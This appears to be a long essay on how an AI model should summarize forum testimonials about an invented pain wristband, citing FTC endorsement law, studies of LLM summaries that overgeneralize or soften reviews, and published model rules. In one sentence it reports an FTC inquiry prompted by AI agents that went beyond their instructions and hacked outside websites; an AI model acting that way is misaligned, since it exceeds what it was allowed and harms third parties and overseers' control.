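The two vague disclaimers did not weaken the message of the first advertisement. They weakened the second somewhat, but about half of readers still said it suggested that new users could expect to lose at least 48 pounds. Stating the average result worked much better, but more than 40% of readers of each advertisement still personally expected new users to lose at least twice the stated average.

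When an advertisement quoted just one customer, who reported a 60-point fall in cholesterol, 58% of readers said it suggested that new users could expect at least as much. The share was 86% when the company made the claim itself, so readers discounted the customer's account somewhat.

Readers were also optimistic when the weight-loss testimonials gave no figures. Only 22% said the advertisement suggested a loss of at least 10 pounds, but 81% expected to lose that much themselves. All the weight-loss advertisements contained testimonials, so the experiment cannot show how much of that optimism readers had before reading them.

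The most effective disclaimer gives the average result, which nobody has measured for most unproven products. An assistant cannot substitute the 85% from the wristband forum, since it describes only the people who posted. It can give the result of a trial of a similar product, such as the Mayo Clinic's finding that about 77% of people improved whether they wore a Q-Ray bracelet or a dummy. Readers can then see how often people improve without a working bracelet, which no disclaimer in either experiment covered.

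These were printed advertisements, and people may read an assistant's answer differently. The next section covers experiments on AI summaries, which are more like an assistant's answers.

### The advertisers' objections

In 2009 the FTC revised its guides on endorsements and stopped treating "results not typical" as a safe way to use an unusual testimonial. Advertisers objected that people already know testimonials describe the best cases. The 2004 results are hard to reconcile with that objection, since many readers expected large losses themselves. The industry also relied on focus groups, which can show how people talk about an advertisement but usually include too few people to estimate how many form a false belief from it.

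Advertisers also said that they often cannot find out what a typical customer achieves. This is a real difficulty, as with the 49,600 wristband buyers who said nothing. But a company that does not know what results most of its customers got has no basis for implying that those results were good.

A later dispute concerns how much evidence a seller needs. In *Misguided*, the lawyers Villafranco, Wolff and colleagues (2022) objected that the FTC issued its new guidance without asking for public comment. They argued that under its 1998 guidance the agency used no fixed formula and considered all kinds of evidence, including animal and population studies, but that the new guidance pushes ordinary products toward the standard for drugs.

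They have a point, because Easterbrook said plainly that the law does not require double-blind trials for every consumer product. The FTC guidance cites other courts that did require controlled trials for particular health claims, and it allows exceptions when a trial is not feasible. None of this helps a seller who has only testimonials. The disagreement is over how far animal and population studies can replace a feasible trial, and a forum thread is weaker evidence than either kind of study.

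### Fake reviews and missing complaints

The Consumer Review Rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and bars companies from paying for positive ones. BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) explains that a company also may not suppress reviews because they are negative, or present a website it controls as an independent source of reviews.

Enforcement began slowly. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC's first public step to enforce its consumer reviews rule was to warn ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026), the letters were not findings that anyone had broken the rule, but a violation can cost a company up to $53,088. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reports that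 on the same day the FTC withdrew an earlier settlement order against Rytr, an AI company that sold a writing tool customers could use to generate reviews, and found that Rytr was not responsible for any fake reviews.

In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The agency alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for its claims, that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews, and that bots posing as real users had posted comments on its social media pages. The FTC has since made the order final. TruHeight and its owners must pay only $750,000 of a $4 million judgment because they could not afford the rest. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reports another complaint in May, against a company called Premium Home Service.

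The rule may discourage some planted posts, but it does not make forum posts reliable. A thread full of sincere, unpaid praise breaks no rule, even if the product does nothing. When an AI tool skips comments with few votes, its answer can leave out complaints that no seller suppressed.

The UK advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, similarly requires advertisers to hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, along with contact details for the person who gave it. Factual claims in a testimonial must not mislead, and the testimonial does not count as evidence for them. An assistant could not meet even the first requirement for most forum posts, because it cannot confirm that a username belongs to someone who bought a wristband.

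### How an assistant differs from an advertiser

An assistant with no stake in the wristband is closer to the author of a book than to an advertiser. The FTC guidance describes an author who publishes *The Miracle Cancer Cure*, about a herb, but does not sell the herb and has no connection with anyone who does. The FTC does not regulate the book's accuracy. But if a company that sells the herb quotes the book in an advertisement, the company must have evidence for the claims the advertisement conveys. By the same reasoning, if the wristband's maker printed an assistant's praise on its sales page, it would still need evidence for the claims conveyed there.

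Free speech law may also limit what the FTC can do. In a comment on an FTC proposal, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs and developers' choices in shaping them.

An assistant should borrow from advertising law only where the reasons behind the law also apply to assistants. The evidence about readers applies well. In the experiments, other customers' stories were enough to convince people that a product works, even without a sales pitch, and a forum summary contains the same kind of stories. Readers may even be less wary of an assistant, since it does not seem to be selling anything. The FTC said in its proposal that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). People may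 not fully believe an answer they don't check, but they are unlikely to discover a mistake in it.

Disclaimers probably fail in AI answers too. If an answer leaves the impression that the wristband works, a closing line about the lack of trials is unlikely to undo it. An assistant should change the sentences that create the impression, as the guidance tells advertisers to do when no disclaimer would be effective.

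An assistant does not share the seller's profit motive. A seller picks its happiest customers and has little reason to mention the others, so their stories are legally suspect from the start. An assistant can report the 60 disappointed wearers alongside the 340 satisfied ones. It also has a good reason to use testimony that a seller could not use as proof, because the user asked what people say. A rule against mentioning untested benefits would make the assistant leave out most of the forum's posts.

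The burden of proof also differs. A seller without evidence can drop the claim and lose only some sales, but an assistant asked a direct question cannot avoid the issue so easily, because the user may take a refusal or a vague answer as a verdict. Substantiation rules mainly restrain sellers who claim too much for their own products. An assistant can also claim too little, so it needs evidence to say either that the wristband works or that it does not.

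Court cases are also easy to misread as evidence. In the Q-Ray case, the FTC had to prove that the advertising was false or misleading. If the agency loses such a case, or never brings one, that does not show that the product works.

Easterbrook's "something less may do" is worth keeping because it matches the evidence required to the claim and the stakes. Users' reports are enough to show that a clasp breaks, and a claim that a cheap cushion is comfortable needs little more. An assistant should expect good trials for a claim that an expensive injection heals tendons, since a mistake could waste someone's money and harm their health.

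### When the assistant earns from the sale

The comparison with an independent author does not hold if the assistant's maker earns money from the assistant's recommendations. Some AI companies sell advertising or take a fee when users buy through their products. In the guidance's example, a company pays a blogger to review its supplement, and the blogger writes that it cures acid reflux, a claim the company never made and has no evidence for. The company is liable for the claim, and the blog post must disclose the payment. If the wristband's maker paid for a favourable answer, the answer would likewise be advertising. Disclosing the payment would tell readers about the bias but would not supply the missing evidence.

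The guidance also says that anyone who takes part in deceptive marketing, not just the seller, is potentially liable, and that the FTC has acted against advertising agencies, retailers and catalogue companies.

A fee on every purchase creates a subtler incentive to recommend buying something rather than nothing. If the assistant's maker earns the same share whatever the user buys, it has little reason to prefer the wristband to a knee sleeve at the same price, but it earns nothing when the assistant says that the knee will probably improve without either. To check whether this affects the assistant's answers, a company could ask it the same questions with and without the shopping features and compare how often it recommends buying nothing.

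The FTC has begun to consider this general kind of hidden steering. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, aimed mainly at undisclosed ideological goals and at state laws that it thinks encourage them. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's broader view that steering outputs toward "unexpected objectives", and away from what users reasonably expect, is likely to deceive them unless the company adequately discloses it. A secret preference for products that pay commission seems to fit that description, but an honest mistake about a wristband probably does not, since technical errors and hallucinations are reportedly not automatic violations under the proposal.

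According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), disclosures would have to be strong enough to counter any contrary impression from the company's marketing or product design. This is the net impression test again, and a notice in the terms of service would be unlikely to pass it if the assistant presented itself as an impartial adviser. EFF argues that the FTC's theory of deception fails on its own terms. The FTC's earlier AI cases were more conventional. Sayyed (2026) lists several, including one against DoNotPay, about companies' claims for the performance of their own AI.

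The FTC is also investigating AI companies directly. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The inquiry followed disclosures that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. The FTC confirmed subpoenas to both companies in mid-October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC wants documents that include marketing materials, but the inquiry centres on safety incidents, and the agency has not said that the inquiry covers advice about products.

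## Keeping the summary from strengthening the claim

An assistant can judge the wristband posts correctly and still overstate what they show in its summary. The details that make a post weak evidence are easy to cut because they read like padding.

### From three posts to one confident sentence

Suppose the assistant has these three posts, which are as invented as the wristband:

- "Three weeks in and my knee is less sore on the stairs. Started physio exercises the same week though, so who knows."
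- "Might be in my head, but I think it aches a bit less at night since I put this on."
- "Wore it for a month. Nothing. Same knee, $40 poorer."

A careful summary takes about 50 words. The table shows how six small edits can turn it into an 18-word efficacy claim.

| Version | Text | What the edit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One wearer said their knee was less sore on the stairs after three weeks, but they had started physiotherapy exercises the same week. A second thought theirs ached a bit less at night, but wondered if they were imagining it. A third noticed no change after a month. | Nothing that matters |
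| 2 | Some wearers said their knees were less sore on the stairs after a few weeks, but they had also started exercises. Some thought their knees ached a bit less at night, but wondered if they were imagining it. Others noticed no change. | The count |
| 3 | Some wearers said their knees were less sore on the stairs after a few weeks. Some thought their knees ached a bit less at night, but wondered if they were imagining it. Others noticed no change. | The other treatment |
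| 4 | Some wearers said their knees were less sore on the stairs and at night after a few weeks. Others noticed no change. | The doubt |
| 5 | Wearers said their knees were less sore on the stairs and at night after a few weeks, though results vary. | The person it did not help |
| 6 | Knees are less sore on the stairs and at night after a few weeks, though results vary. | The speakers |
| 7 | The wristband relieves knee pain on the stairs and at night within a few weeks, though results vary. | The difference between feeling better after putting it on and feeling better because of it |

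None of the three people said that the wristband relieves knee pain, and the first said that they could not tell. Several harmless-looking edits strengthen the claim. Changing "one wearer" to "some wearers" turns one person into a group. The caution "results vary" suggests that everyone benefits to some degree, when one of the three felt nothing.

A model can make all six edits at once. If it writes several drafts, it should check the last one against the original posts, because each draft is so similar to the one before it that comparing the two would reveal little.

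### Narrow findings turned into general ones

The best evidence on some of these edits comes from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a number, so that "75% of patients" became "patients"; moving a result from the past tense to the present, so that "improved" became "improves"; and turning a finding into advice. The wristband table shows the first two changes, and an example of the third would be "wear it at night".

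Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. For the three worst models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in those written by experts who summarize medical articles for a journal's readers.

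The study counted a conclusion broader than the original wording as an error, even where the evidence might have justified it. This matters less for forum posts, which almost never justify a broader conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and companies have since replaced them. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so there is no reason to assume the problem went away by itself. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims. It suggests that models may find such claims too credible, which is one possible cause of the problem, but it did not test whether this leads models to write more such claims.

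*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine had significantly fewer of the conversational expressions speakers use to show they are unsure. Formal expressions of uncertainty became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Forum members also express doubt conversationally, with phrases like "who knows" and "might be in my head", so their doubts are probably just as easy to lose.

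### Softened reviews and repeated themes

Product reviews resemble forum posts more than scientific papers do. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had six models summarize individual Amazon reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. In the paper's final version, the label changed in an average of 26.42% of cases (UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* gives 26.5%). For the reviews alone, the average was about 22%.

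The July 2025 version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the direction of the changes for four of the models. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% by the fourth. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reported that the models "have a tendency to lean positive", but these figures don't support that.

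Complaints were affected too. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.6% of all reviews were positive and lost that label, and 5.3% were negative and lost that label. Positive reviews usually far outnumber negative ones on Amazon, and if this sample had at least twice as many, a negative review was more likely than a positive one to lose its label. The models seem to have moved strong opinions of both kinds toward the middle.

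One of the paper's reviewers objected that it did not compare the models with human summarizers, who also change the tone of what they summarize. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they could not say whether the models or people were worse. They also chose the 1,000 longest reviews, which may mix praise and complaint more than a typical forum post does.

Some summaries also drew more on the beginning of a review than on the middle. This happened in 5% to 8% of review summaries by the first four models, and in about 20% and 24% by two models the researchers added later. Many forum diaries start out hopeful and end with a refund request, so an assistant that relies on the opening would report the opposite of what the writer concluded.

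Summarizing hundreds of reviews together creates another problem, which Zhai and Ching (2026) studied on Amazon in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*. Amazon's system finds the most common themes in the reviews, judges the tone of the reviews that mention them, and uses a small language model to write a paragraph from the results. A review that mentions none of those themes doesn't affect the paragraph.

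This system favors fake reviews because they resemble one another. In an archive of Amazon reviews, Zhai and Ching found that 50% of those they classified as fake mentioned a common theme, compared with 42% of the others. They then looked at Amazon's summaries of 16,921 products. When a review-checking website had rated a product's reviews low in credibility, the average theme in the summary appeared in 12% of the reviews, compared with 6% for other products. Products more likely to have fake reviews also had summaries that were more positive than their star ratings would predict.

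Nobody can be sure which reviews are fake, so the study relied on indirect signs, such as whether Amazon itself sold the product. But the explanation fits well with the finding that the difference in how many reviews shared a theme disappeared among expensive products. Fake reviews of those products cost sellers more because sellers usually refund the reviewer's purchase.

The same thing could happen in a forum without planted posts. If 50 honest wearers repeat "better circulation" from the sales page, and the unhappy wearers each describe a different problem, a summary of common themes will feature better circulation and may omit the problems.

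Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found a similar tilt on the travel site TripAdvisor. They compared AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews, using a program that scores tone from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for poorly rated hotels and those with few reviews, and exceeded 0.4 for some of the worst.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The program adds up positive and negative words, and a text with many positive words scores close to 1 even if it includes a complaint. A fair summary of a hotel that most guests liked could therefore score higher than the average of its reviews, which includes some very low scores. Good hotels' scores also had less room to rise. The pattern is still a concern, because an unproven product with a small forum resembles a hotel with few reviews.

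The hotel result is consistent with the Amazon figures from Alessa and colleagues. Their models summarized one review at a time, so they could tone down a complaint but not drop it in favor of other reviews. A tool that combines a hundred reviews can leave out a minority's complaints altogether.

### How much summaries influence readers

UC San Diego's press release opens with the claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. In the experiment behind this claim, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

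The difference is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 60%, not 32%. More importantly, Alessa and colleagues used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the experiment did not measure the effect of ordinary summaries. By the July figures, about 4% of review summaries made this mistake. If the other 96% had no effect on buyers, a 32-point rise in 4% of cases would increase purchases by a little over one percentage point overall.

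UC San Diego explains several paragraphs later that the researchers chose extreme examples. But the opening sentence drops the condition and makes a general claim, much as the models did with medical abstracts.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters what people read first. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Each person read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four user reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each step. The researchers reversed the judgments in Amazon's real summaries to create positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

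The AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. User reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people leaned toward the reviews.

Participants underestimated the summary's effect on them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews about 16% of the time, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. The altered summaries were more one-sided than real ones, and people may judge a pain remedy differently from garbage bags. Still, a chat assistant's summary is usually the first thing the user reads and often the only thing, since few people follow the links. Users may therefore never see the kind of reviews that corrected participants' first impressions in the experiment.

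### Repairs for each loss

Telling the model to be accurate, the simplest fix, has done badly in tests. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of an overly general conclusion nearly doubled. ChatGPT-4o's summaries overgeneralised more often than the original medical abstracts did, by 45 points with a plain request and by 60 with the request for accuracy. Alessa and colleagues told a small Llama model not to alter a review's sentiment or omit any part of it. The model changed the sentiment in 15.2% of summaries, compared with 14.5% without the instruction, and the share of summaries that favoured the opening over the middle rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. None of the 18 methods they tried worked for every model and every problem.

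Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better in one study. At a temperature of zero, the odds of an overly general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, a more typical setting. A company building an assistant can make this change, but users of a chat app usually can't.

More specific rules may work where general instructions fail, because they specify which words the model should keep. Each rule below addresses a loss shown in the wristband table. None of the experiments described here tested the rules together, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

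The assistant should attribute every claim in the sentence that states it, with words such as "one wearer said." An opening line such as "here is what users say" is too easy to forget three paragraphs later. In the FTC's experiments, readers gave a customer's claim somewhat less weight than the same claim from the company, so saying who made the claim may help.

The assistant should write "two of the three people who posted" rather than "many users", and it should also count those who mention another treatment. But numbers can sway readers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Govers and colleagues on AI summaries of social media discussions, in which showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers more likely to adopt the majority's view. A reader who sees "85% positive" may do the same. Giving the number of buyers who never posted should make the majority look less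 impressive, but this has not been tested.

A summary should keep the writer's doubt and the reason for it. Suppose someone posts that their knee pain eased after they began wearing a wristband, but that they had also started exercises that week, so "who knows". A model might summarize this as "the wristband may relieve knee pain", which sounds cautious but leaves out the exercises. A better summary would include that "they had started exercises the same week and could not tell which had helped".

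*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a test of AI-written medical summaries, provides a good way to check whether a summary has strengthened a claim. The first step is to check whether the claim appears in the summary, and the second is to check whether it is still as uncertain as it was in the original. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists other questions to ask about a summary, including whether it presents a tentative idea as established fact or one source's claim as a broader consensus.

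If the answer quotes a satisfied wearer, it should also quote a dissatisfied one. Paraphrase is especially likely to obscure reports from people who felt nothing, because "no change" has no details and is easily reduced to "results vary". The quotations should roughly reflect the proportions in the forum. With 340 favourable posts and 60 unfavourable ones, one complaint for every five or six recommendations would be fair. Few answers need that many quotations, but an answer that quotes one of each should give the counts next to them, because the pair alone could make the forum look evenly divided.

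The answer should say whether anyone has tested the wristband before it reports what users say about their knees. The placement experiment gives some support for this order, since what people read first shaped their judgment. But user reviews were just as influential when they came second, so a string of enthusiastic quotations could undo a cautious opening. The FTC staff's herbal tea example also suggests this. The assistant should therefore use few quotations, wherever it puts them.

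When an assistant says that a product works, it should cite an adequate test rather than a forum, except for the rare dramatic effects that users can see for themselves. A forum thread can support "one wearer said their knee was less sore" but not "the wristband relieves knee pain", even if a hundred people in the thread say so. The assistant can check each link by asking whether the linked page could show that the sentence citing it is true.

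Applied to the three posts, these rules might give:

> A search found no tests of this wristband. Of three people who posted results, two said their knees hurt less after they began wearing it. One of those two had started physiotherapy exercises the same week, and the other wondered if they had imagined the improvement. The third paid $40 for the wristband, wore it for a month and said their knee was the same.

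Someone who asked for a quick summary may find this too long. It is about three times as long as version 7, and an assistant could not describe 400 posts in the same detail. But the assistant can replace individual caveats with counts, such as how many writers had also changed something else. It can also cut less important details, such as whether a knee hurt on the stairs or at night, before cutting the number of people or their doubts.

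### What an "AI-generated" label does

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested whether labelling a summary as AI-generated makes readers more careful. They studied 152,634 users of a car-sales website in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses with no label, and others saw one labelled "AI-Generated".

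People who saw the label requested a dealer appointment for 2.97% of the cars they viewed, compared with 2.51% for people who didn't. But they bought 38 cars, compared with 70. Choi and colleagues think that people took the label to mean that a computer had systematically processed a large number of reviews, which made both the strengths and the weaknesses more believable. The researchers did not observe this directly, but the effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

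When the summary listed only strengths, people bought 87 cars with the label and 85 without it, so a label seems unlikely to protect readers from a summary that omits complaints. In the wristband case, it might even mislead them further, if they assume that an AI summary of three posts reflects the whole forum. Telling readers how many posts the assistant read would correct that assumption more directly.

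### AI text that comes back as a source

An overstated summary can outlast the conversation it appeared in. *Recirculation* occurs when AI-written text about a product goes online and an assistant later retrieves it as a source.

Suppose a gadget blog asks an assistant about the wristband and publishes version 7. The seller then quotes the blog on its sales page. Later, another user asks whether the wristband works, and a second assistant finds the forum, the blog and the sales page. The assistant appears to have three sources, two of which say plainly that the wristband relieves pain, but all three are based on reports from the same three people, one of whom felt no effect.

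The second assistant may summarize the blog accurately and still be wrong, because the blog no longer contains the count, the exercises or the doubt. Each new summary can also leave out more. If the first assistant had stopped at version 4, the second could take the claim from there to version 7 without seeing the original posts.

Neural retrievers, search programs that use AI to choose relevant pages, may favour text written by language models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues that reported this bias. AI-written pages already seem common among sources, since Allaham and Diakopoulos's detector flagged 16% of them. Neither finding shows how often a product claim passes from an AI summary to a web page and back into an AI summary. Obscure products are probably at greatest risk because few other pages mention them.

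To avoid treating repeated claims as new evidence, an assistant can trace each claim to a person who used the product or a study that tested it. A page that offers neither adds no evidence, however confident it sounds. Searching for a distinctive phrase may show that several pages copied the same text, and their dates may show which came first. If the assistant can trace a claim only to an anonymous article, it should leave the claim out or say that it could not find who originally made it.

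An AI system should also write sentences that won't mislead when copied without their caveats, because people who reuse an answer often take only one sentence. For example, it should write "two of three people who posted said their knees hurt less" rather than "the wristband relieves knee pain," so that the next reader can still see how little evidence there was.

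## Writing the conclusion for the user

An answer needs a conclusion as well as careful wording. A user who asks whether the wristband works, and gets three accurate paragraphs about who posted what, still has to work out the answer alone. The assistant has usually read more of the evidence than the user will, so it should say what the evidence shows, even if the conclusion is that nobody knows whether the wristband works.

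### The order of the answer

The first sentence should answer whether the product does what its seller claims. The answer can be "yes", "probably not" or "nobody knows", but "opinions are mixed" only describes what people on the forum think. The next sentence should give the main reason for the answer, which is usually a test result or the lack of one.

Next, the assistant should summarize the users' reports, including how many people were disappointed and, if it can find it, how many bought the product. It should then give one or two reasons why the reports cannot settle the question. For the wristband, the best reasons are that knee pain comes and goes and that people who improve are more likely to post. Few people would finish reading a full list of biases. When the reports can settle the question, as with a clasp that keeps breaking, the assistant should say so just as plainly.

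The answer then gives known harms and costs, and ends with what would change the verdict, such as a trial comparing the product with an identical-looking dummy. A user who rereads the answer a year later can check whether anyone has run that trial.

The verdict goes first because many people read only the opening, and because AI product summaries influenced shoppers more when read before the reviews. If someone is in danger, the response should address that first. For example, if a user plans to replace insulin with a supplement, the first sentence should be about the insulin.

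### Verdicts by evidence and stakes

A product's price and risks should change the advice to the user but not the verdict on efficacy, because they do not affect whether the product works. The table combines price and risks with the four states of evidence.

| What tests show | Verdict on efficacy | Cheap and harmless | Expensive | Physically risky | Replaces an effective treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
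| No test exists | Nobody has shown that it works | Try it if you like | Wait for a test, or buy something tested | Don't use it | Keep the treatment |
| Tests are too weak to tell | Still unknown | Try it if you like | Wait for a better test | Use it only in a proper trial | Keep the treatment |
| Good tests found no effect | It doesn't work for this purpose | No reason to buy it | Don't buy it | Don't use it | Keep the treatment |
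| Good tests found an effect | It works, by about this much | A reasonable purchase | Compare it with cheaper options | Weigh the benefit and risk with a doctor | Ask a doctor how the two compare before switching |

These are defaults. Someone with ALS, which no treatment helps much, might reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone with a sore knee.

In the first two rows, the verdict also depends on how plausible the claim is. Among untested products, "nobody knows" suits an elastic knee sleeve, "probably not" suits the wristband, and "almost certainly not" suits the network cable. Giving all three the same verdict would hide what the assistant knows about similar products.

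A product that probably doesn't work can still be worth buying. Suppose the wristband costs $40 and has a 7% chance of working, the illustrative figure from earlier. Since 40 ÷ 0.07 is about 570, the purchase makes sense for someone who would pay at least $570 for a wristband that was certain to work. A person in daily pain might well pay that. If the wristband cost $400, the threshold would be about $5,700, which far fewer people would pay. The buyer should also consider whether spending the money on something else would be more likely to help.

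A refund guarantee reduces the cost less than it seems to. If the wristband's buyers improved as much as the people who wore dummy wristbands in the Mayo Clinic trial, most would feel better before a 30-day guarantee ran out and see no reason to return it, even if the wristband itself had no effect.

### An answer about the wristband

The answer below uses the invented figures for the wristband, along with the real result for the Q-Ray bracelet.

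> Probably not. I found no tests of this wristband, and in a trial of another bracelet sold for pain, about 77% of people improved whether they wore the real one or a dummy. I found 400 forum posts that report a result, and in 340 of them the writer's knee felt better. At least 90 of those 340 writers had also started exercises or physiotherapy. The company says it has sold 50,000 wristbands, and I found nothing about how the other buyers got on. The posts can't show whether the wristband made the difference, because knee pain comes and goes and people whose knees improve are more likely to post. A trial that compared it with an identical-looking dummy could change my answer, but more posts like these wouldn't. The wristband costs $40. Two people reported blisters under the clasp, so you should take it off if your skin gets sore. If your knee is hot and swollen, you should see a doctor promptly,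 whatever you decide about the wristband. If you have arthritis, researchers have tested exercise much more thoroughly, though the average benefit is modest.

If a user wants a one-line answer, the AI could write, "Probably not. Nobody seems to have tested it, and a similar bracelet did no better than a dummy." This leaves out the posts but keeps the verdict and the reason for it.

The next table goes through two worse answers sentence by sentence. The credulous answer treats forum posts as if they were trial results. The dismissive one treats the lack of a trial as if a trial had found that the product doesn't work.

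| Answer | Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | "Yes, it seems to help most people." | Makes an efficacy claim that only posts support |
| Credulous | "In a large user community, 85% reported relief." | Gives the share of people who posted, and leaves out the buyers who didn't |
| Credulous | "Results vary, and research is still emerging." | Implies that everyone benefits somewhat and that studies are under way |
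| Credulous | "For best results, wear it every day." | Gives advice that assumes the wristband works |
| Dismissive | "No, this scam has been debunked." | Claims a test that nobody ran, and accuses the seller of fraud |
| Dismissive | "There is no scientific evidence for it." | Doesn't reveal whether anyone looked |
| Dismissive | "The fans are paid or feeling the placebo effect." | Accuses strangers, and gives a cause that nobody has measured |
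| Dismissive | "Save your money." | Decides for the user without mentioning the price |

The dismissive answer is probably right that the wristband doesn't work, but it gives the user poor reasons to believe that. Someone whose neighbour sincerely believes the wristband works will know that not every fan is a paid liar, and may disregard the rest of the answer.

### A cable and a peptide

For the network cable, with an invented price of $300, the answer can be much shorter:

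> The $300 cable almost certainly won't make your music sound better. It carries music as packets of numbers, so any working cable delivers the same recording. Plenty of owners say it sounds warmer, but the ones I found knew which cable they were hearing. The only real risk is losing the $300. I'd change my mind if listeners could reliably tell it from an ordinary cable in a blind test. You can run one at home if the shop accepts returns.

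A runner who asks whether to inject BPC-157 for a sore tendon needs a firmer warning, although the verdict on efficacy is less negative:

> Nobody knows whether BPC-157 heals tendons in people, and I'd advise against injecting it. Animal studies look encouraging, but FDA scientists found no clinical studies in patients with tendonitis. Many users say they healed faster, but they can't know how fast they would have healed without it. Its safety is uncertain too. One review of its use for injuries found only three human studies, with 30 people in all, and vials sold online may be contaminated or hold the wrong dose. US officials have said that for now they don't intend to act against pharmacies that prepare it, but that doesn't mean it is safe or works. A sound randomized trial in people with tendon injuries could change my answer. A physiotherapist can suggest strengthening exercises, which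 researchers have tested much more.

This answer combines "nobody knows" with "I'd advise against it". An assistant limited to one verdict would have to exaggerate either the case against the peptide's benefits or the case for trying it.

### What published rules say

Several organizations have written rules for nearly the same problem. OpenAI has the Model Spec for its AI models, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Wikipedia's editors have rules for articles about medicine and fringe theories, and Google has guidelines for the people it pays to rate the quality of search results.

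OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document built on five values, two of which, honesty and human agency, apply directly to the wristband question. Objectivity remains the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for one side of an argument, but the model should not assume they want that just because they would probably like to hear it. An assistant that remembers a user's love of supplements should therefore give them the same verdict it would give anyone else.

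In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave models more specific instructions for this problem, telling them to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Models could say that no facts support a practice, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to talk the user out of it. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counted as a form of lying. OpenAI has revised the document several times since. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "how long will the wristband take to fix my knee?" In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

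Anthropic's rules rely more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to give balanced information on contested questions but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. They regard too much caution as a real drawback. When a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, they generally favour letting that person decide.

Wikipedia editors are expected to support medical claims with reviews, textbooks and statements from major medical bodies, and may not cite forum posts for them. Wikipedia's guideline on fringe theories adds that an article should not make an idea look more accepted than it is. Some claims are so obscure that no scientist has bothered to refute them, so if only informal sources promote a theory, editors may use informal but reliable critics to answer it.

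Google's guidelines are more favorable to forums. Since December 2022, Google has asked raters to consider whether a page's author has first-hand experience of the subject. Under the guidelines, even a health page about personal experience can rate highly if it is trustworthy, safe and consistent with expert consensus, but some medical information should come only from experts.

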